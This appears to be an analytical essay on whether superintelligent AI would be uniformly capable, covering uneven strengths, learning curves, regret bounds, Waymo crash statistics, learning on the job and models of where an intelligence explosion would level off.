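Skeptics also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, but it weights every possible problem equally, which doesn't fit the tasks people care about. Careful reading, for instance, helps with law, medicine and programming. Kelly compared general-purpose AI to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs but none very well, and results since then don't fit that comparison very well. GPT-6 Astra solved almost every problem on FrontierMath Tier 4, although OpenAI sells it for many other kinds of work.

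The argument from competition for capacity is stronger, but Goldfeder and colleagues allow an exception that greatly weakens it. A general system can match the specialists if it contains them, for example by sending each question to a different part of its network, as many large models already do. It might also run a separate program for some tasks, as a computer can run one program for fast chess and another for slow chess. The trade-offs then apply to the whole system rather than to a single network.

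Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect unevenness to last for a different reason. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI systems have a different architecture and history and therefore fail in different places. In image recognition, their example, a change too small for people to see can make a program give an absurd label to a picture it had labelled correctly. A 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see, which counts against critics who took the errors as proof that such programs understand nothing. People have blind spots too, and nobody takes optical illusions as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

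Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that people will probably keep some strengths as long as their architecture differs from AI's. They think a system with superhuman abilities and odd deficits is much more likely than one that surpasses people at virtually everything. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls the first kind a savant system.

Ordinary computers provide some support for the idea that a system with a strange method will make strange errors. Many programming languages give the sum of 0.1 and 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004 because they store fractions in binary, while a child could give the right answer. The error has persisted for decades, even as computers have become enormously faster. However, it rarely does harm, and programmers who need exact decimals can store them differently. The example doesn't show that such errors must remain, or that people will be better at anything that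 matters.

### Whether people are general

When people compare machines with themselves, human ability looks general, which Goldfeder and colleagues call an illusion. Evolution made humans good at what their survival required, such as walking and recognising objects, and because everyone finds these tasks easy, hardly anyone notices how much skill they take. Other abilities seem impressive only because people are so bad at them. Goldfeder and colleagues say that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not hard to write a program that plays far better.

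Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected in December 2025 that this argument confused general intelligence with the universal intelligence that Legg and Hutter defined. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little of each, so they can handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

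The two sides disagree about whether to call human ability general, but they agree about what people can do and that human ability is very uneven. That agreement matters more to the uniformity claim than the disagreement does. It means that some of the unevenness people see in AI comes from using themselves as the standard.

Goldfeder and colleagues do not think that any of this limits AI to the human level. They propose that researchers aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. Such a system might be very bad at a task and then surpass everyone at it within days, so its abilities would be uneven at any given time, but no weakness would be permanent. The paper's criticism of generality is therefore hardly an argument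 against superintelligence.

### How quickly weaknesses disappear

Weak spots in recent models have not lasted long. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, and with a second harness it used fewer moves than the median human tester on nearly every level. By then, the March score was no longer good evidence of a deep difference between people and language models.

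When models overcome one weakness, however, testers can usually find another. ARC Prize designs its tests to measure what it calls the "residual gap" between AI and the human ability to learn any skill efficiently. As models improve, it looks for new tasks that people find manageable and models do not. ARC-AGI-3 is the third test in the series. Because designers choose tasks that models fail at, a model's benchmark profile is a biased sample of its abilities and exaggerates its weaknesses. Companies then work on those same tasks, so later scores may exaggerate how much those weaknesses have shrunk.

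Designers have found a new gap each time, which is evidence that unevenness persists, but the gaps have also moved. A fair test of whether they are shrinking would be to measure how long designers have to search before they find one. Nobody seems to have done this.

### What one index can summarise

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a single scale of intelligence loses much information, at least where different abilities are only weakly correlated. But language models' abilities are strongly correlated. A model that outperforms others on a mathematics test usually also does better on tests of programming and general knowledge.

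Epoch AI has used this to combine many benchmarks into one index. The method, which Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2025 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. It then chooses the numbers that best fit the known scores according to

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

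As with Elo ratings, only differences matter. If $\alpha_b$ is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and one extra unit of capability raises the score to 73%. For a model already four units above the difficulty, another unit raises the score only from 98.2% to 99.3%. The method puts saturated and unsaturated tests on a common scale, so researchers can compare models that never took the same test, provided other tests link them. Genewein and colleagues call the method benchmark stitching and recommend it for projecting future progress.

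The index is good evidence against the idea that models differ from one another as much as a squirrel and a dolphin do. It is much weaker evidence about whether any one model is equally good at different tasks. If three models score 10%, 20% and 30% at reading clock faces, and 70%, 80% and 90% at algebra, the two tests are perfectly correlated and one number ranks the models on both. Yet all three models are much worse at reading clocks, which a child can do, than at algebra. The method records clock-reading as the more difficult benchmark because it is harder for these models. A strong correlation means that the models share a pattern of strengths and weaknesses, but it doesn't limit how uneven that pattern can be.

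Part of the correlation may also arise because newer models have usually had more computing power and training data than older ones, so they do better on nearly everything. Similarly, among children between four and fourteen, the taller ones tend to know more words because both height and vocabulary increase with age. The correlations would probably be weaker among models from the same month, which is consistent with different models leading different Arena boards.

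Even across all models, a single score does not capture every difference in ability. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for the main patterns in models' benchmark scores. The largest was general capability. The second was a contrast between models that were good at long tasks with tools but weaker at vision and mathematics, and models with the opposite strengths. He named this pattern "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, which were the clearest examples of the first group.

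### Uneven and still far above people

In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that intelligence is not a single quantity and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But they deny that these will stop AI near the human level. They point out that animal intelligence also has many dimensions and human intelligence has many limits, yet humans, unlike chimpanzees, went to the Moon.

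The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is a good one, partly because humans' lead varies across tasks, and chimpanzees may be ahead at some. In a 2007 experiment, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu was better than university students at remembering where numerals had flashed on a screen for a fifth of a second. Later tests suggested that people can match him with practice. Even if people couldn't match him, chimpanzees would gain very little from this advantage. The comparison shows that an uneven lead can be overwhelming, but not that AI will gain such a lead.

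A system's abilities can also be uneven while all exceeding the human level. Suppose that people achieve 90% of the best possible result at recognising faces, 30% at chess and 5% at designing enzymes, and that a system achieves 95%, 85% and 40%. The system is better than people at all three, by very different margins, and could still improve a lot at designing enzymes. Unevenness alone is therefore not an argument against superintelligence. Critics must also claim that systems will stay below the human level at some tasks, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel do. They would also have to show that these tasks are numerous or important, since the usual definitions require a system to surpass people only at virtually all tasks.

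How much a remaining weakness matters depends on the work. If a system succeeds 99.9% of the time at each of nine steps in a job and 60% of the time at the tenth, it will finish the whole job on only about 59% of attempts. Until the tenth step improves, a less capable but more consistent worker may be more useful. An employer can give that step to a person or another program. An opponent, however, would try to make the weak step come up as often as possible, as the attackers did against KataGo.

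## What practice in a domain adds to a capable system

Practice usually makes a person better at a step they keep failing. It also supplies information, which raises the best achievable result. A superintelligent system would start from a much higher level of skill, but it could still gain from this information. The best doctor in the world would diagnose villagers more accurately after a year in the village, because by then she would know their histories.

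A system could be near-perfect, given what it knows, and still improve with practice as it learns more. Even AIXI, a theoretical model of an optimal agent, would have to learn the rules of chess. A very capable system's gain from practice would depend on the task, and for some tasks it can be calculated.

### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how a learner's error rate falls with experience. Over a wide range, many such curves roughly follow

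$$E(n) = E_\infty + a\,n^{-b}$$

where $n$ is the number of cases the learner has seen. $E_\infty$ is a floor, the error that remains however many cases it sees. The other term is the reducible error, and the exponent $b$ determines how fast it shrinks. To halve the reducible error, experience has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/b}$. If $b$ is 0.3, this is $2^{3.33}$, or about 10.

Suppose a system diagnoses faults in lorry engines. The floor is 5%, and after 1,000 engines the reducible error is 20%.

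| Engines seen | Reducible error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 15% |
| 100,000 | 5% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5% | 7.5% |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 engines reduces the error by ten percentage points, while going from 100,000 to a million reduces it by only 2.5 and takes a hundred times as many additional engines.

An exponent of 0.3 is realistic for language models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated an exponent of 0.28 for the amount of training text. Other tasks have different learning curves. For example, a child who works out how to play noughts and crosses stops losing almost at once.

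A more intelligent system can start with less error because it can apply what it knows from other fields. If its reducible error is always a quarter of another system's, it does as well after 1,000 engines as the other does after 100,000. It might also learn at a faster rate, though there is less evidence that this is possible. With an exponent of 0.6, halving the reducible error would take only about three times the experience. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found that better network designs lowered the whole curve but hardly changed the exponent. They compared only neural networks, so a different kind of learner might still learn at a faster rate.

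The floor is harder to lower. If two engine faults make exactly the same sound and are equally common, a system that can only listen will get half of these cases wrong, however intelligent it is. Sometimes the equipment sets the limit. In 1959 the psychologist Edward Crossman reported that workers who made cigars on a machine kept getting faster for years, until they approached the machine's top speed.

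A learning curve may also flatten because the learner is limited. Someone who fits a straight line to a curved relationship will keep making the same errors however much data they get, while a better learner would try a curve. So a flat learning curve does not prove that nobody could do better with the same information.

### Choosing among unfamiliar options

For one simple kind of task, mathematicians have proved how much any learner must lose while it gains experience. A learner has $K$ options and $T$ trials. On each trial it picks an option and receives a reward between 0 and 1, which partly depends on chance. Its regret is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by always choosing the best option. Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire proved that when there are at least as many trials as options, every learner faces some set of options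 on which its expected regret per trial is at least

$$\frac{1}{20}\sqrt{\frac{K}{T}}$$

With 10 options, the square root is 0.1 for 1,000 trials and 0.01 for 100,000. Multiplying by 1/20 gives guaranteed losses of 0.005 and 0.0005 per trial. The best known methods have losses that shrink at the same rate, so only the constant is in doubt. A hundred times as much experience therefore reduces the worst-case loss per trial tenfold.

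The limit comes from chance. A learner that divides 1,000 trials equally among ten options tries each one 100 times. If an option succeeds half the time, its measured success rate will typically be off by about 0.05, so the learner can easily overlook an option that is better by 0.1. After 10,000 trials of each option, the typical error is 0.005, and a difference of 0.1 is obvious. No amount of thinking can recover information that the trials did not provide, so the limit applies to a superintelligent system as much as to a simple program.

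But the bound describes the worst case, in which the learner has no idea beforehand which option is best. Prior knowledge can reduce the loss. A chemist who can rule out eight of ten catalysts has only two left to test, which lowers the square root for 1,000 trials from 0.1 to about 0.045. One who already knows the best catalyst loses nothing. It also helps to know how the options are related. A cook who has tried an oven at 180 and 200 degrees has a good idea of what would happen at 190, whereas in the worst case trying one option gives no information about the others.

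The worst case is also fairly harmless, because its options are nearly equally good. If one option is better by a clear, fixed margin, a good learner soon finds it, and its regret per trial then falls almost in inverse proportion to the number of trials. A superintelligent system that knew a lot about the world would probably face the worst case rarely, and mainly in fields where its knowledge did not apply.

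### Arguments that practice is indispensable

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that it is impossible to get good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practice. He disputes the forecast that automated AI research would soon lead to superintelligence in every field, but his argument also applies to a system that is already superhuman in many fields.

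Reed thinks programming is unusual because code is both a record of the work and the work itself. For most other tasks, the training text contains descriptions and advice. For example, it has biographies of presidents but no record of the steps that would teach a model to be president. He compares this to training the chess program AlphaZero on commentary instead of games. Even a model that needed a thousand times fewer examples would not solve the problem if there were no relevant examples to learn from.

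Reed also doubts that simulation can replace real-world practice. A system that practises in a data centre needs a way to score its attempts, and the score may not reliably measure success. On one well-known programming benchmark, according to Reed, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed's more speculative argument, which he traces to the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that some information does not exist until people act. For example, customers may not know how much they will pay for a product they have never seen, so nobody can look it up.

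This last argument is good, but it doesn't support the claim that practice is necessary for most things. One of Reed's examples of a task without data is closing a Series B, a start-up's second major round of investment. Most founders who manage this have never done it before. They learned elsewhere how to explain a plan, read a contract and tell when someone is losing interest. A capable learner needs related experience, which may be much easier to find than a record of the exact task.

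*Superintelligent AI Will Make Mistakes*, an essay that also opposes the idea of near-perfect systems, argues more generally that learning requires failure, so a system that is still learning must sometimes fail. It adds that there is always a harder task, however capable the system becomes.

Failure is hard to avoid when a learner starts out ignorant, as the regret bound shows, but it need not do much harm. An engineer can find out how much a beam will bear by breaking a small one in a laboratory, and medical students learn from mistakes that other doctors made long ago. A system also need not fail at a particular task just because harder ones exist. A calculator will run out of digits if the numbers are long enough, but it can still add up a restaurant bill.

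The argument is more convincing as a prediction about how people would use such systems. When engineers learned to build reliable 100-metre bridges, their clients asked for longer ones. Owners of a superintelligent system would probably also give it work near the edge of its ability, where it would make more mistakes, so its failure rate would depend partly on how hard the tasks they chose were.

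### Learning on the job

A language model's parameters usually stay fixed while people use it. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, described a consequence of this on his website, Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), after spending over a hundred hours trying to get models to edit transcripts and pick out clips. Their first attempts were decent, but the models did not improve over the months as his human editors did. A model might learn his preferences during a session and then lose them when it ended.

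Patel imagines a saxophone lesson in which each student has to leave after making a mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes before trying. No student would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became. Patel thinks that summaries of a model's past sessions have the same weakness. He found that a programming model would undo an improvement after its memory had been compressed, because the summary left out the reason for the improvement.

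Continual learning is the ability to keep learning while working. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job on the spot as easily as a human. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on Patel's essay that people and models differ in degree. He argued that people mostly learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. Models can do this too, but they are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, though both abilities are improving.

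Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested a simple form of learning on the job in *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025). Models answered a series of problems one at a time. After each answer, the model could edit a file of useful methods and code, which it read before the next problem. The researchers did not change the model's parameters or tell it the correct answers. One of the tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved 10% of these puzzles without the file and 99% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than doubled its score on a difficult school mathematics contest and gained about nine percentage points on graduate-level science questions. Smaller models gained much less, partly because they had fewer good solutions to save.

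Most of the gain in the Game of 24 came after GPT-4o wrote a program that tries every combination, then saved and reused it. It could have written the same program for the first problem, so it had room to improve without new information, and keeping its own work was enough to achieve almost all of that improvement. A more capable system might have needed no practice. No single program answers science questions, and the gain on those was much smaller.

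The experiment used quite old models and self-contained problems, so it doesn't settle how memory would affect a system working in a hospital or a factory. But it does count against the strongest reading of the saxophone analogy, because written notes are enough for some tasks.

### How much data people and models need

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel returns to sample efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls the difference close to a million-fold, but by his own figures it starts at about 50,000-fold, which is still enormous.

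One objection is that people also learn from what they see and touch, which Patel says would bring their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. He replies that blind and deaf people take in far less and are just as intelligent. Another objection is that evolution did the early training. Patel answers that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little for the parameters of a large model, so most of what an adult knows must be learned in one lifetime.

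A larger model also needs less data, and the brain has perhaps twenty times as many connections as a frontier model has parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula makes it possible to check how much this could explain. They found that a model's error in predicting text was approximately

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the amount of training text, and $E$, $A$ and $B$ are constants. When developers divide their computing power between the two in the best way, the parameter term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the parameter term completely. The data term could then grow by a factor of 1.82 without increasing the total error, so the amount of text could shrink by a factor of

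$$1.82^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

This agrees with Patel's figure of about ten, so greater size alone would explain very little of a gap of 50,000. If his comparison is fair, people learn in a way that current models do not, and a superintelligent system might learn from far less data than today's models.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because some of the extra text teaches a frontier model more languages, statutes and chemical reactions than any person knows. But Patel points out that models still learn inefficiently after this general training. Companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for a single skill, such as turning old papers into polished documents, and models then practise each task hundreds or thousands of times.

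Inefficient learning can still produce excellent results. Patel himself notes that a company trains a model once and then uses it in billions of sessions, so training can be worthwhile even if it wastes data. A person who had to read every public program to become a competent developer would never finish, but a model can. This works well only when the data exist, so Reed's argument still applies.

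### The record of driverless taxis

Driverless cars have a long public record of driving outside the laboratory. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. By comparison, Patel observes that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive.

Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities. The human figures come from police reports, exclude freeways and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. For injury crashes, they also include a correction for unreported crashes. The table shows how far Waymo's crash rate was below the human rate at five points in time. The figure for 7.1 million miles comes from *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), and the figure for about 57 million comes from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are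 Running Out*. The others come from Waymo's update at 170 million miles, its June 2026 update and its current figures.

| Driverless miles | Any injury | Airbag deployment | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | 80% lower | – | – |
| 57 million | – | – | 85% lower |
| 170 million | 82% lower | 83% lower | 92% lower |
| 220 million | 82% lower | 82% lower | 94% lower |
| 271 million | 82% lower | 82% lower | 95% lower |

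The apparent steady improvement in the last column is based on very few crashes. Waymo's cars were in about three serious crashes over 271 million miles, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. By chance, a fleet with the same underlying safety could easily have had one or eight. The true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%, a range that includes every figure in the column.

Crashes with any injury are far more common, about 180 in all, so their rate is a better guide. It has hardly changed relative to human drivers. If we count the some 20 million test miles Waymo's cars had driven by 2020, mostly with a person at the wheel, its experience grew roughly elevenfold between the first row and the last. With an exponent of 0.3 and no floor, injury crashes should have fallen from 20% of the human rate to about 10%, but they fell only to 18%. The comparison is rough, because the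 method for calculating the human rate changed and Waymo moved into new areas. Even so, one would expect a larger drop if practice alone determined the crash rate.

Waymo probably can't eliminate some of its remaining injury crashes by driving better, because other drivers cause them. Compared with the human rate, Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections and 97% fewer that involved no other vehicle, but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. These rear-end crashes now make up almost half of its injury crashes. The figures count every crash regardless of fault, and a car stopped at a red light can do little about a driver behind it who is looking at a phone. Without the rear-end crashes, Waymo's reduction would be 89% instead of 82%.

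Waymo carried out most of these analyses itself. Insurance claims provide a partial check, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than among drivers overall. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The record therefore provides little evidence of how the system would do on an unmapped mountain road.

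Industry-wide data also show no clear improvement with experience. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles in California between 2020 and 2024. The rate fell by 0.023 a month, which would add up to a large decline over five years, but the monthly figures vary so much that a trend this large would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time.

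Waymo's cars were already much safer than human drivers at 7.1 million miles, so most of the learning had happened earlier, on test drives and in simulation. The public record covers only the later learning, in which much more practice has modestly improved average safety. Nobody can yet measure how much that practice has affected the rarest and worst crashes.

### Experience shared among copies

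When engineers improve Waymo's software, every car can receive the improvement, so each car does not have to learn to drive separately. Atlanta is the newest city in Waymo's figures, with 8.6 million miles compared with Phoenix's 92 million, yet the injury crash rate there is already 87% below the human rate. This suggests that much of what the system learned elsewhere still applied in Atlanta, although about seven crashes are too few for a precise comparison.

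Patel expects general AI systems to have the same advantage. Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like* describes hypothetical companies in which millions of copies preserve and share everything any of them learns. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* notes that a team of AIs never has to wait for its one expert, because the team can copy that expert and its memories.

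With an exponent of 0.3, a thousand copies that share all their experience reduce the reducible error by a factor of $1000^{0.3}$, or about 8, compared with one copy working for the same time. A day of their work would be worth almost three years of one copy's. But only general lessons can spread in this way. Suppose that half of a new employee's errors come from not knowing the profession and half from not knowing this particular firm. If $N$ copies each handle $n$ cases at a different firm, the error of each is

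$$E_\infty + a\,(Nn)^{-b} + c\,n^{-b}$$

The last term depends only on a copy's own experience. If each of the two reducible terms is 10% for a single copy, a thousand copies reduce the first to about 1.3% but leave the second at 10%. The first term falls almost eightfold, but the total reducible error falls only from 20% to about 11.3%.

Patel thinks people underestimate how much work is specific to a particular workplace. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a dinner at which a biologist said her job included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that image classification was a standard problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel argues that training a model for each such task would not be worthwhile, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and has many small tasks like this, which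 a person can simply pick up.

He also expects diminishing returns from sharing. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot from their clients, but the next thousand would learn less because they would mostly meet the same problems. A commenter below the essay replies that a large group of copies could still learn new jobs faster than a person, even if it needed a thousand times as much data, because it could collect the data in tens of thousands of places at once. But the commenter says a system could not learn to win wars this way, because nobody can send a thousand copies to fight a thousand different wars.

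### Simulation and better inference

Simulation can replace real practice entirely when the simulator contains all the rules, as it does for programs that learn Go from self-play. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI systems may relieve a shortage of training data by generating their own experience, in simulations and in the real world. A driving simulator falls between Go and Reed's unknowable customers, because its designers know how cars brake but have to guess how a drunk cyclist will behave. Practice in the simulator cannot correct a wrong guess.

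Simulation is still very useful for rare events. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have a serious crash about once every 4.8 million miles. Waiting for enough of these crashes to learn from would be slow and cruel, but engineers can replay one near miss in a simulator thousands of times with small changes.

A more intelligent system could also learn more from each real observation. Suppose one of 1,000 connections in a row is broken, and a test can show whether a signal reaches any chosen point. A technician who checks the connections one at a time may need 999 tests. One who starts in the middle and halves the remaining section each time needs at most ten. Better reasoning cannot lower that maximum further, because nine tests with two possible outcomes each can distinguish at most $2^9 = 512$ cases.

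More detailed observations can lower this minimum. A saxophone student who hears only "right" or "wrong" learns much less from each attempt than one whose teacher says her lower lip is too tight. A capable system could look for the most informative feedback, which current training often does not provide.

According to *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a superintelligent system might be only three times as productive as scientists if they mostly have to wait for experiments, but it might be a thousand times as productive if they routinely miss discoveries that existing data would support. The essay leaves both possibilities open. General relativity may have been one such missed discovery, since Einstein needed so few new measurements. Developing new drugs probably depends more on waiting for experiments, because nobody can yet work out all of a compound's side effects without giving it to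 people.

### How soon the gains run out

Practice soon stops helping when a task has few rules, gives immediate feedback and stays the same. Once GPT-4o had saved a program for the Game of 24, it had little left to learn about the game. Gains can also end early because the lowest achievable error rate is high. Seeing a million tosses of a fair coin, for example, doesn't improve the next guess. Waymo had only two injury crashes that involved no other vehicle in 271 million miles, so more practice could hardly reduce such crashes further in the conditions where it drives.

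Practice adds more when the important events are rare, when results take years to appear, or when each workplace has its own habits. A superintelligent system that joined a hospital would have to learn which machine gives false readings and which surgeon never answers messages. It would probably learn these things faster than a person, but until it did, an experienced nurse might do better at some of the same tasks.

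If a domain keeps changing, the gains from practice may never run out. Fraudsters alter their methods when banks learn to recognise them, and manufacturers redesign their engines. If engine designs changed so often that only the last 1,000 engines were a useful guide to the next one, the diagnostic system in the earlier example would keep learning, but its error rate would stay at 25% however long it worked.

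This is also where greater intelligence would help most. A system with a quarter of the reducible error would stay at a 10% error rate instead of 25%. If the engines never changed, both systems could eventually learn from a million of them, and the more intelligent system's error rate would fall to 5.6% and the other's to 7.5%.

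## Forecasts of an intelligence explosion and where growth would stop

A system that diagnoses engine faults gets better with experience, but its ability to learn stays the same. In an intelligence explosion that ability would grow too, because AI systems would take over designing their successors. A forecast of such an explosion has to cover how fast it would go and where it would end. Some writers assume, without examining the question, that growth would stop only at a near-perfect system, and then ask what a perfect reasoner would do.

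### AI that improves AI

AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, such as writing code for new models and running experiments. Ord calls any such loop recursive self-improvement, whether people still do nearly all of the work or none of it. To model the loop, researchers usually let the growth of ability depend on current ability. If $A$ is a measure of ability, they write

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = f(A)$$

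and most of them choose $f(A) = kA^r$. When $r$ is 1, doubling the ability doubles the rate of improvement, and $A$ grows exponentially, like money at a fixed rate of interest. When $r$ is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. For example, if $r$ is 2, $k$ is 1 and $A$ starts at 1, the solution is $A = 1/(1-t)$. It reaches 10 at $t = 0.9$, 100 at $t = 0.99$ and 1,000 at $t = 0.999$, and it goes to infinity as $t$ approaches 1.

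Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite growth in a finite time. People who use such curves think only that they fit some part of the growth. He also shows that infinite growth in a finite time is harder to get than the equation suggests, because real improvement comes in rounds. A company has to design and train one model before that model can help with the next. Infinite growth requires the length of a round, which he calls the generation time, to shrink toward zero fast enough.

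Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in 1985. Suppose that AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and then run on the faster computers themselves. The next doubling takes them one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, however, the first five take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. Speed then grows 4,096-fold each year, which is extremely fast but only exponential. A minimum generation time, which Ord thinks likely, would limit the rate of growth without determining how high ability can go.

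### Growth with a plateau

Exponential growth in nature usually levels off. Bacteria in a dish double until they run short of food. The standard equation for this subtracts a term that starts out tiny and ends up dominating:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA - \frac{kA^2}{K}$$

The second term cancels a thousandth of the growth when $A$ is a thousandth of $K$, and half of it when $A$ is half of $K$. Growth stops when $A$ equals $K$. Ord suggests that super-exponential growth could level off in the same way.

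The early part of such a curve contains very little information about the plateau. The table shows two processes that both start at 1 and at first double about once a year.

| Years | Plateau at 1,000 | Plateau at 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 999 | 512,000 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 999,000 |

After five years, ordinary measurement error would make it impossible to tell which process was which, although one of them will end a thousand times higher. Similarly, Ord argues that whether growth in any explosion would run to infinity depends on the whole relation between ability and improvement, so measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out infinite growth.

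The equation also does not specify what $K$ represents. Growth may slow because the system has little room left to improve, in which case the plateau is near-perfection. It may also slow because the system has become so large and complicated that each improvement causes new problems, and then it may stop far below the best possible system. Models without a plateau are no better as evidence. Many of those based on economics include diminishing returns in a form that can slow growth but never stop it. Ord attributes this to the simple equation they use, since slightly more flexible equations easily produce a plateau.

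According to Ord, discussions of self-improvement sometimes tacitly assume that an intelligence explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence, and then treat the resulting system as omniscient or perfectly rational. This assumption is convenient because a forecaster who makes it doesn't have to work out what the system would be bad at. In chess, for example, it is easier to say that a perfect player makes no mistakes than to say which mistakes a particular engine will make.

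### Six kinds of ceiling

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling that might stop an intelligence explosion, and only the highest is a limit of intelligence itself. Even a system at that ceiling would need experiments to learn about the world. It could still lose a game that started from a bad enough position, and it could not predict chaotic systems far ahead.

Resources could impose a lower ceiling. The Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy. A mind that used the whole galaxy might be more intelligent than one that used a single star, but nobody could build it soon, because matter and signals can't travel faster than light. At a constant speed of expansion, the volume within reach grows with the cube of time, so waiting twice as long gives eight times the volume. This growth is much slower than doubling every month.

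The hardware in use may impose a ceiling below that, since the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. The type of algorithm may impose one too, since a process that only refined neural networks would stop at the best neural network, even if a different kind of program could do much better on the same chips. Training data can also run out, especially for skills that people have never put into words and for the details of a specific workplace. Finally, the process may stall before it reaches any of these ceilings because the system that starts it has some flaw. For instance, the system might be good at speeding up existing methods but unable to invent new ones.

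If every intelligence explosion continued to the limits of intelligence, all of them would end at the same level, and a head start would only decide who got there first. If growth stopped below those limits, they could end at different levels. For example, two companies might start with equally capable systems, but one can buy only existing kinds of chip while the other owns factories that can make a new kind. Or one might have the records of a million patients while the other has none. Their systems could improve at the same speed for years and then stop at very different levels.

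Such a ceiling need not apply equally to every subject. A shortage of medical records would hold back diagnosis but not pure mathematics, where a computer can check proofs without them. So an explosion that stopped for lack of data would probably produce a system that was much better at some tasks than others. The stop need not be permanent, because somebody might later collect the data or invent the new chip.

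### Superintelligence in AI 2027 and its successor

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems that automate AI research and become superintelligent within about a year. The forecast behind it, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), assumes that a system able to do the work of the best programmers arrives in March 2027, and estimates the dates of three later milestones, ending with superintelligence. The median date for superintelligence is April 2028, with an 80% range from June 2027 to after 2100.

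They also estimated how long people would need for each step without help from AI. For the last step, from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in general, their median was 95 years and their 80% range ran from 2.4 years to a million years. A range that wide means they had very little idea how much work it would take.

Kokotajlo and Lifland define superintelligence as being much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Specifically, the system's lead over the best professional must be twice the best professional's lead over the median one. This standard is relative to people and doesn't require near-perfection. But no system could meet it at every task, because none can beat a careful adult at noughts and crosses.

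AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to that forecast, requires the same lead at "virtually all" cognitive tasks, which removes the problem. It measures the lead in standard deviations. Suppose the best member of a profession is three standard deviations above the median, or about one in 740. A superintelligent system would have to be six further up, at nine. If ability follows a bell curve, only about one person in nine billion billion would be that good, and the number of people who have ever lived is tens of millions of times smaller than that. But this describes only how rare the ability would be among people. It doesn't show that the system would be near-perfect, since even the fastest of nine billion billion runners would be slower than a motorcycle.

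In the successor model, ability keeps rising past this milestone and levels off at what AI Futures Project calls the limits of intelligence. AI Futures Project reports that these limits usually have little effect on the time needed to reach superintelligence. So the assumption that growth ends near perfection hardly changes the forecast dates, but it does affect predictions about the world afterwards that are based on the end of the curve.

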